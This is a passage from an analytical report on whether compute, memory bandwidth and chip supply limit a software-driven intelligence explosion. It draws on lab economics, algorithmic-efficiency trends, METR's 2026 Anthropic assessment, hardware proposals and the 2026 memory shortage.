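The assumption has some basis, though. AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input seems to be a hard limit yet. But the formula treats the two inputs alike, and computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If p were strongly negative, labour should have become the main bottleneck and the share of companies' budgets spent on compute should be shrinking, but it has not shrunk. This is evidence against a low ceiling if K means total compute, but much weaker evidence if K means the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed far less.

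### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how companies respond when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If companies buy much more compute per employee, compute and labour are substitutes. If they hardly change the mix, the two are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other.

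They ran the calculation twice and got opposite answers. With total research compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which corresponds to a p of about 0.6, so a shortage of compute would not cap progress. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

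The difference comes from prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute could replace labour. But frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The labs kept paying for these experiments instead of replacing them with more staff, which suggests that staff were not a good substitute.

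The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate of OpenAI's spending in Cunningham and colleagues implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Because Whitfill and Wu's method uses only changes over time, the wrong ratio would do no harm if it were constant, but a change in the ratio over the decade could distort both results.

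The first result is also uncertain. The elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute was calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of research. With a = 0.5, however, that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

Their prices also leave out the memory wall, because they are calculated per arithmetic operation at the chips' rated speed, which has improved faster than memory bandwidth. If many experiments were limited by memory bandwidth, the cost of running them fell more slowly than these prices did. The labs would then have bought the extra compute in response to a smaller fall in price, which would make the first estimate of the elasticity even higher.

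### Estimates from 2026

Newer work has not settled the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research. It notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves a full account of compute to future work.

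Cunningham and colleagues avoid the need for a production function by asking how much more productive research becomes each time AI gets slightly better. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
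- Capability rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency is multiplied by e, or about 2.7.
- The third number is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of capability.

The loop can sustain its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, so the third number has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out to 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They do expect the productivity gain per point to be rising.

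In this framework, a shortage of experiments would lower that third number. Each new model would be better at research than the last but would speed up research by less, because more of its ideas would be waiting to be tested. The loop could therefore pass the threshold for a while and then drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. One of their examples is kernel efficiency: if kernels already use half of what a chip can do, their efficiency can at most double. Savings from better data movement alone would also produce a growth spurt.

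An AI company could measure the elasticity directly by giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

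## What recent progress shows about the room left in software

Progress on a fixed stock of chips would end once no better algorithms were left to find, even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. Some sceptics think that point is close, because good engineers soon reach the limits of their hardware. But AI companies have kept finding large improvements, though they were also buying far more chips.

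### The brain as a yardstick

Sceptics start from the human brain. They estimate that its synapses perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that a GPU might need up to 10¹⁶ operations to imitate each second of that activity. Over a billion seconds of learning, or 32 years, this comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, no more than OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. Over half a billion years, evolution produced similar ways of learning in distant branches of the animal kingdom, and AI researchers have since rediscovered much the same solution in neural networks. Sceptics argue that if a method several orders of magnitude better existed, evolution or AI research would probably have found it.

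Compared with the brain, GPUs look much weaker on memory than on arithmetic. Each synaptic operation involves at least one read and one write, so the brain accesses memory about as often as it computes. A high-end GPU of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second but only about 10¹² memory operations. Matching one brain's arithmetic would take between a tenth of a GPU and ten GPUs, but matching its memory operations would take a hundred. Holding the brain's estimated 10 terabytes would also take a hundred.

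Batching avoids much of the memory bottleneck. By the same estimates, GPT-4's training took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations but only 10²² memory operations. A hundred GPUs could likewise run many copies of a brain-sized model. But batching does not help a single copy gain new experience faster.

Sceptics also point to video games. Programmers needed only a few years to exhaust what each generation of hardware could do, and then new hardware gave them more room. No programmer could run a modern game engine on a graphics card from 2000. A software intelligence explosion would have no new hardware to raise the limit.

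Critics reply that some people contribute far more to science than others with brains of about the same size, so better "software" must be possible without more computation. The argument also seems to conflict with how far humans have pulled ahead of other apes, which should not have happened if evolution had already made ape brains efficient. Sceptics answer that this happened once, when language let people pass on knowledge, and cannot happen again. But people can pass on only what they can put into words, while AI systems could copy everything they have learned. Computers can also run long chains of calculation much faster than neurons can. One critic who expects hardware to stop progress eventually still allows for software gains of one to three orders of magnitude first.

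The sceptics were mainly arguing against an explosion within hours or days. A million GPUs could do nearly 10²⁶ operations a day at full speed. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ operations to train and each further step took ten times as many, the first step beyond human level would take 12 days and the second about four months. Even without software improvements, this would allow rapid progress within a year.

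### Falling training costs

Measurements of algorithmic efficiency do not yet show a limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Cunningham and colleagues use a lower figure of threefold a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. This would help a company short of bandwidth. If a model can learn as much from less text, training takes fewer steps, which reduces both data movement and arithmetic.

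AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these models advanced the frontier, and some used much less compute. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of recent growth in capabilities, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

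The largest training run known in late 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most twice as much. In a three-month run on H100s, data movement starts to reduce utilisation at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is more than 200 times what those models used. Data movement between chips therefore probably slowed their pretraining little.

The word "most" allows exceptions, however. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 could produce an equally good model with a third of that. Even if both guesses are right, the most capable models still need more computation than the disclosure might suggest.

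### Faster progress in 2026

METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It tracked the company's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared their recent progress with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with an uncertainty interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up.

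METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered memory bandwidth or what it concluded.

The speed-up has other possible explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the published scores and finds that they fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If the jump came from Mythos being larger, it reflects extra computation as well as better software. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic was catching up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps because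 it adopted the same technique later. A new technique can speed up progress once without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration across the industry to April 2024, before AI agents could contribute much to research.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, uses a different measure, pretraining loss. Also called log-perplexity, it measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by METR researchers Cotra and Denain, fits two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly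 seven times as fast.

The acceleration is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. But the contrast is partly due to how little had happened earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power that had been available all along. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

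Pretraining loss also does not capture much of AI progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Some of this gain comes from o3 reasoning at length before it answers, and generating those extra tokens requires more decoding and memory traffic.

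A similar effect may explain why OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in the 2026 data but capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Neither pretraining loss nor an ordinary capability score accounts for those tokens, which matter most on chips with limited bandwidth.

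Progress has continued since METR's assessment of Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

### More chips at the same time

All these gains came on chips that compute much faster than they can fetch data, so the memory wall did not prevent progress from speeding up. But the stock of chips was not fixed. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. Newer chips also have more memory bandwidth.

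Anthropic's disclosure makes this growth more important. If most training runs stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP while spending quadrupled each year, the company could probably run more experiments close in size to its main training runs. Much of the spending went on serving customers, so the increase in these experiments may have been modest. Still, a company with a fixed number of chips could run more of them only by reducing the compute each one uses.

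Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed although its training compute was growing no faster than before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that this counts against the view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing unless compute growth speeds up too. Davidson does not think it rules out a ceiling at several times today's pace, because progress has not yet come close to that speed.

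Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, this labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first step and somewhat more confident in the third. His view of the second, which depends on computing power for experiments, changed only slightly. He thinks the evidence makes accelerating progress more likely, but says it "could still go either way".

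### Algorithms that need scale

Holding chips fixed also limits the size of the largest training run, which matters if the best algorithms work well only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

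They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2017 gave a factor of about 77, and the gap kept growing with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule for another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 percent of the total, and both help more at larger scale. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models depend on long extrapolations.

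Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same research to estimate what would have happened without growth in training compute:

| Training compute, 2017–2025 | Gain in efficiency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Growing as it did historically | 21,400-fold | about 7 months |
| Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155-fold | about 13 months |

Even the lower figure comes mostly from the transformer. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, its advantage over the LSTM is between 28-fold and 91-fold, so everything else together improved efficiency by a factor of about two to six in eight years. If research at today's scale progressed that slowly, a software intelligence explosion would be very unlikely. But 10¹⁸ FLOP is a hundred-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP, and nobody has measured how much algorithms could improve with training runs fixed at the larger size.

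These estimates include arithmetic but not memory. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixtures of experts as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with scale. In practice, the gain is smaller on chips that run out of memory before arithmetic capacity, because inactive experts still take up memory.

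No one has measured the effect of scale on reinforcement learning as cleanly. Forethought expects the effect to be large, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving sooner. A company with few chips can still discover methods that work best at scale. Epoch AI found that this was true of the most effective innovations in DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek developed with limited computing power.

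Scale dependence does not necessarily make an explosion less likely. Past progress would have been slower with fixed compute, which suggests future progress would be too. But researchers have had little time to look for algorithms that work only at today's scale, and AI researchers might find many if the chip supply stopped growing. Anthropic's 2026 models offer some support for this view, since most used no more than about twice the computation of the largest run known in 2024.

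### How far away the limits are

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, directly estimates that software's limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI able to automate AI research. The effective compute used to train AI has grown about tenfold a year recently, so this range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

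The estimate has two parts. Forethought assumes that the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. The gap is four orders of magnitude, or between two and six with the uncertainty in both numbers. Forethought then lists ways to learn more efficiently than a human:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
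| Enough data for the size of the network | 10–100,000 |
| More time on relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Extending the differences between people | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 |

Multiplying these together gives between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap and 14 seems too high.

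The largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. The rule calls for 20 pieces per synapse, or 2 × 10¹⁵ in total. Animals don't live long enough to get that much data, so evolution may have compensated with a larger network than the data justified. But the Chinchilla rule describes transformers, and the best balance of size and data for a brain could be very different.

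Forethought and the sceptics both estimate that human learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. The sceptics think this is close to the best any learner can do, while Forethought expects AI to do much better. Results from current AI can't settle this, because no system has yet learned more efficiently than humans do.

Anthropic's disclosure also bears on this estimate, because low training compute is evidence of fast progress but leaves less room for more. If the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train instead of 10²⁸, software will already have closed two orders of magnitude of the gap with human learning, and 4 to 14 will remain instead of 6 to 16.

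Forethought measures all of this in training FLOP and does not estimate memory separately. It mentions memory access only once, as a constraint that computers have and brains may not. It adds that evolution could develop the brain's hardware and software together, which is impossible when the chips are fixed.

Memory affects some of the listed improvements more than others. Better material needs no extra bandwidth, and a smaller network trained on more data would take up less memory. Coordination could need more bandwidth, since Forethought imagines copies exchanging their internal numerical states instead of words. Even if data movement cancelled the gains from coordination and from escaping the brain's physical constraints, the other factors would still multiply to about 3 to 11 orders of magnitude, before correcting for overlap. On this method, the memory wall alone would not bring the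 limits close. But the factors are guesses, and together they imply a gain far beyond anything researchers have measured. The largest measured gain Forethought cites is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

The distance to the limits matters because Forethought's simulations assume that the return to research falls steadily, reaching zero at the limits. The median starting return is 1.2, based on computer vision data with several adjustments. One adjustment lowers the return from 3 to 1.7 because some past algorithms depended on ever larger hardware. With fixed computing power, the simulations give about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten.

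If the return starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limits, and progress stops accelerating. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, that happens after about two orders of magnitude of progress. Bringing the limits three orders of magnitude closer would end the acceleration only slightly earlier, after about 1.3. The starting return matters more. If it were 2.4, progress would accelerate for more than six orders of magnitude. The memory wall is therefore more likely to stop an explosion by reducing what each improvement adds to research than by bringing the limits closer.

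## How soon better memory and interconnect could arrive

If better algorithms stopped speeding up research because chips could not move data fast enough, an AI company would need new chips with more bandwidth, more memory or faster links. Progress would then depend on how quickly manufacturers could deliver them. Software alone would no longer drive the intelligence explosion, though it could still be fast if the wait were short. So far, memory has improved much more slowly than algorithms. The bandwidth of an HBM stack has doubled about every three and a quarter years since 2013, while algorithmic efficiency has grown three- to sixfold every year, according to estimates.

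### Whether hardware has stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that run language models with fewer bits, expects little improvement from new hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers 2025), he reasons that a computer has to bring distant pieces of information together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed to combine information, but he argues that the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. A processor's large caches use the same technology as its small ones but are slower because signals have further to travel. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

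In his view, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Manufacturers have since added features that each help only once, such as special units for matrix multiplication, HBM, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

From this, Dettmers concluded in December 2025 that scaling had one or two years left. Each equal gain in AI performance takes several times the resources of the one before. While GPUs improved exponentially, companies could afford these gains with roughly steady increases in spending. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially instead. Dettmers doesn't expect AI to change this outlook, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal and thinks even a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of HBM.

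The main published reply came a week later from Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at the cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu points out that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running models often uses less than 10 percent. He also argues that current models were built on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the effect of the newest clusters. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), he added that AI agents could already help write the GPU kernels needed to use the idle capacity.

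Fu's argument favours a software explosion, because using existing chips more fully requires no new ones. But doing so would not remove the memory wall. Raising utilisation in training from 20 to 100 percent would give at most a fivefold gain, and much of the idle capacity in decode is idle because memory is too slow.

Price data are also evidence against a peak in 2018. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Some of that gain came before 2018, but the performance per dollar of AI chips has also risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. Shorter number formats can't explain the increase, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half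 as long therefore has the same measured performance.

This measure covers only arithmetic, and Dettmers is mainly concerned with memory, but memory bandwidth per dollar has improved too. A GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 system offers 1.76 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100. Its bandwidth grew almost as much as its arithmetic speed, so bandwidth per dollar rose about 1.7 times. Rubin then raised bandwidth per GPU from Blackwell's 8 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s, within a year of Dettmers writing that the last significant generation had arrived.

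Developers had not yet fully exploited 4-bit arithmetic either. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that pretraining a model with 405 billion weights is about 1.9 times as fast in 4 bits as in 8. This supports Fu's point that models lag behind the hardware. Dettmers may still be right that there is little left to gain below 4 bits, where quality falls quickly.

Dettmers forecast that scaling could end in either December 2026 or December 2027. The earlier date now looks wrong, though the later one remains possible. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects to have one with more than twice that by January 2028. Much of the progress in 2026 also came from better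 algorithms, which Dettmers had expected to bring only small gains.

### Four proposals for better hardware

Ma and Patterson propose four ways to build hardware better suited to decode. They describe these ideas as research opportunities, which suggests that large-scale use is still some way off.

The first, high-bandwidth flash, addresses memory capacity. It stacks chips of flash, the type of memory in solid-state drives, in the same way that HBM stacks DRAM:

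| | HBM4 stack | High-bandwidth flash stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | 40 watts | under 80 watts |
| Delay before data arrives | 10–100 nanoseconds | thousands of nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Tolerance for repeated writing | high | low |

A model with 10 trillion one-byte weights would fill 209 of these HBM4 stacks but only 20 flash stacks. Flash capacity still doubles every three years, while growth in DRAM capacity is slowing. Flash's long read delay matters little for weights, because the chip uses them in a predictable order and can request them early.

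But flash wears out with repeated writing, so it cannot hold a KV cache that grows with every token. This makes it much less useful for AI researchers with long contexts, whose caches take up most of the memory. Flash could still hold text that rarely changes, such as a large body of code that many copies consult.

Very large models would benefit more from flash. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, estimated that until 2028 or 2029 NVIDIA's systems would lag behind alternatives such as Google's TPUs in serving models with tens of trillions of weights, because each group of linked NVIDIA chips has too little HBM. Flash could help NVIDIA catch up sooner if it reached the market before then.

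Ma and Patterson's second proposal, processing near memory, puts processors close to the memory but on separate chips, and could deliver two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Processing in memory, an older idea, puts the processors on the memory chips themselves and could deliver five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. Ma and Patterson still prefer processing near memory for data centres, because processors made in DRAM factories are slow and power-hungry, and they take up space on the memory chip that could hold data.

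Software is another obstacle for processing in memory. Each processor can access only its own bank of 32 to 64 MB, so software would have to split Llama-3-70B's weights into at least 2,200 pieces that rarely exchange data. Near-memory processors could work with pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so five to nine pieces would be enough. Roy's *AI is hitting a wall* is more favourable to computing inside memory, but many of its examples are drones and medical devices. Ma and Patterson also think it may work on mobile devices, where models are smaller and saving energy matters more.

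3D stacking, the third proposal, is a form of near-memory processing that places processors and memory on top of each other. Vertical wires connect them across their whole surface, which avoids the crowded edge of the chip. The simpler version adds processors to the bottom layer of an existing HBM stack. This leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three, because data travels a shorter distance. Rubin's memory, which uses roughly 470 watts at full speed, would then need about 160 to 235 watts. Custom stacks with more and denser connections could also increase bandwidth.

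Heat is the main difficulty because a stack has less surface through which to lose it. Designers could run the processors at a lower speed and voltage, which would slow decode only a little because it performs few operations on each byte. Such a chip would be poor at training, so a company would probably need other chips for that. Memory makers and processor designers may also have to agree on a standard connection.

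Their last proposal is a network designed for low latency. It could connect the chips so that messages pass through fewer of them. In a 16-by-16 grid of 256 chips whose edges wrap around, a message may need up to 16 hops. Arranging the same chips in four dimensions, with four chips along each, reduces the maximum to 8. Switches could also add up partial results in transit, and chips could put small incoming messages straight into fast on-chip memory instead of DRAM. More radically, a chip could reuse an earlier result instead of waiting for a late message, if the model's answers remained good enough.

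Ma and Patterson give no overall factor for these changes, but by Erdil's formula they would speed up a single copy of a model more than a similar improvement in memory bandwidth. However, networks with fewer hops may carry less data per second, which would hurt training and large batches.

### From design to delivery

The wait for new hardware depends on how much of the supply chain has to change. Existing factories can often produce a better network or chip layout. A new kind of memory may need new production steps, and a large increase in supply needs new factories.

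| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Training a successor model | about 3 months |
| Interval between NVIDIA GPU generations since 2022 | about 2 years |
| Interval between HBM generations | 1 to 3 years |
| Delivery of advanced chipmaking machines | 12 to 18 months |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | about 2 years |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |
| Gigawatt data centre | about 2 years |

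Chip companies develop several generations at once, so the time from a chip's first design to volume production is probably longer than the interval between generations. A company that ran short of bandwidth would therefore not have to wait a whole development cycle for a new chip. With a new GPU every two years, the next one would be a year away on average. But it might not meet the company's needs, because its designers would have fixed the balance between arithmetic and memory long before.

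According to Epoch AI, building a processor factory in the United States takes about two and a half to three years, and permits and other preparation can add more. A new memory factory goes through similar stages. After construction, the manufacturer has to install equipment, test the production process and increase the share of chips that work (苏, 2026, *“存储之王”爆赚286亿美元*).

Epoch AI also estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. This delay would apply to a company trying to get round the memory wall by buying more chips of the same kind. It can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but expanding a large stock tenfold may require new data centres and factory capacity.

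### The memory shortage of 2026

Even existing types of memory are hard to buy. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the standard memory in new servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Manufacturers have barely been able to increase supply in response. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, but TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that shipments grew only about 4 percent.

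DRAM that used to cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit now costs about $2, and the price of HBM4 is heading towards $4 per gigabit. At that price, the 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin would cost about $9,200. The shortage also affects the DDR5 in conventional servers, which AI agents rely on heavily, and makes it more expensive to store the KV caches of waiting copies.

SK hynix, one of NVIDIA's main HBM suppliers, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that long-term agreements with 14 major customers already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including orders still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029. Customers want more than twice as much as it can supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). SK hynix plans to spend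 much more on equipment and factories in 2027, but warns that output will grow less than spending because HBM takes more resources to make and finer circuits no longer increase capacity as much as they used to.

The shortage may already be affecting chip design. Besides cutting Rubin's official bandwidth, NVIDIA has reportedly replaced some 12-layer HBM4 stacks with 8-layer ones. SK hynix says customers choose shorter stacks to spread a limited supply over more accelerators. An 8-layer stack holds a third less data than a 12-layer stack of the same DRAM chips. Shorter stacks would let a company get more arithmetic units, but each GPU would have room for fewer AI copies with long contexts.

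Forecasts of when supply will recover vary. SK hynix has an interest in convincing customers that memory will stay scarce, since scarcity has raised its operating margin to 80 percent. Gerry Chen, head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that earlier memory booms ended when new supply arrived. Industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect the leading manufacturers' supply to first shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters.

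A software explosion that began during the shortage could still use all the chips already in data centres, because those chips have their memory installed. The shortage would matter if slow data movement stalled the explosion. A rich AI company could outbid other buyers for some memory, but until new factories opened, most of what it gained would otherwise have gone to them.

### Which delays AI could shorten

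AI systems could also work on the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories.

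| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models: months | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making new chips: many months | about 65% | about 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | about 80% | about 5 orders of magnitude |

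Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for the first two loops together and 90 percent for all three, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. It calls these numbers very rough. If software improvements alone don't produce an intelligence explosion, a slower one could therefore still happen later through hardware.

The estimate for chip technology relies on past gains in arithmetic, where each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. Over the two decades covered by Gholami and colleagues' data, arithmetic speed doubled about 16 times and DRAM bandwidth fewer than 7 times. If returns to research differed by the same ratio, each doubling of research would have produced about two doublings of bandwidth. The chip technology loop needs more than one doubling to accelerate, so two would still be enough, but by a much smaller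 margin. Forethought also expects lower returns when research labour grows without a matching increase in laboratories and equipment.

Chip design is probably the easiest stage to speed up, and AI already helps with parts of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. In 2021, Google researchers reported that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that could take engineers months. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPU, though outside researchers dispute that it outperforms conventional design software.

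Software can check a circuit or score a layout quickly, which makes circuit design and layout well suited to AI. Memory research depends more on physical experiments, such as testing whether a taller stack overheats or too many of its connections fail. Partly for this reason, Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Much of the relevant knowledge also passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, so AI companies have little of it to train on.

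Faster design would shorten only part of the wait. Suppose a chip with more bandwidth takes two years to design and another 18 months to manufacture and install. If AI systems could design it in a month, it would still take 19 months to arrive, down from 42. Low-latency networks could probably arrive sooner than custom 3D stacks or high-bandwidth flash, because they depend less on new manufacturing methods.

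Some of the physical delays could shrink too. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Epoch AI suggests that robots could speed up construction and that companies could apply for permits before they have the money to build. But it doubts such measures will prevent a slowdown in the growth of computing power over the next few years.

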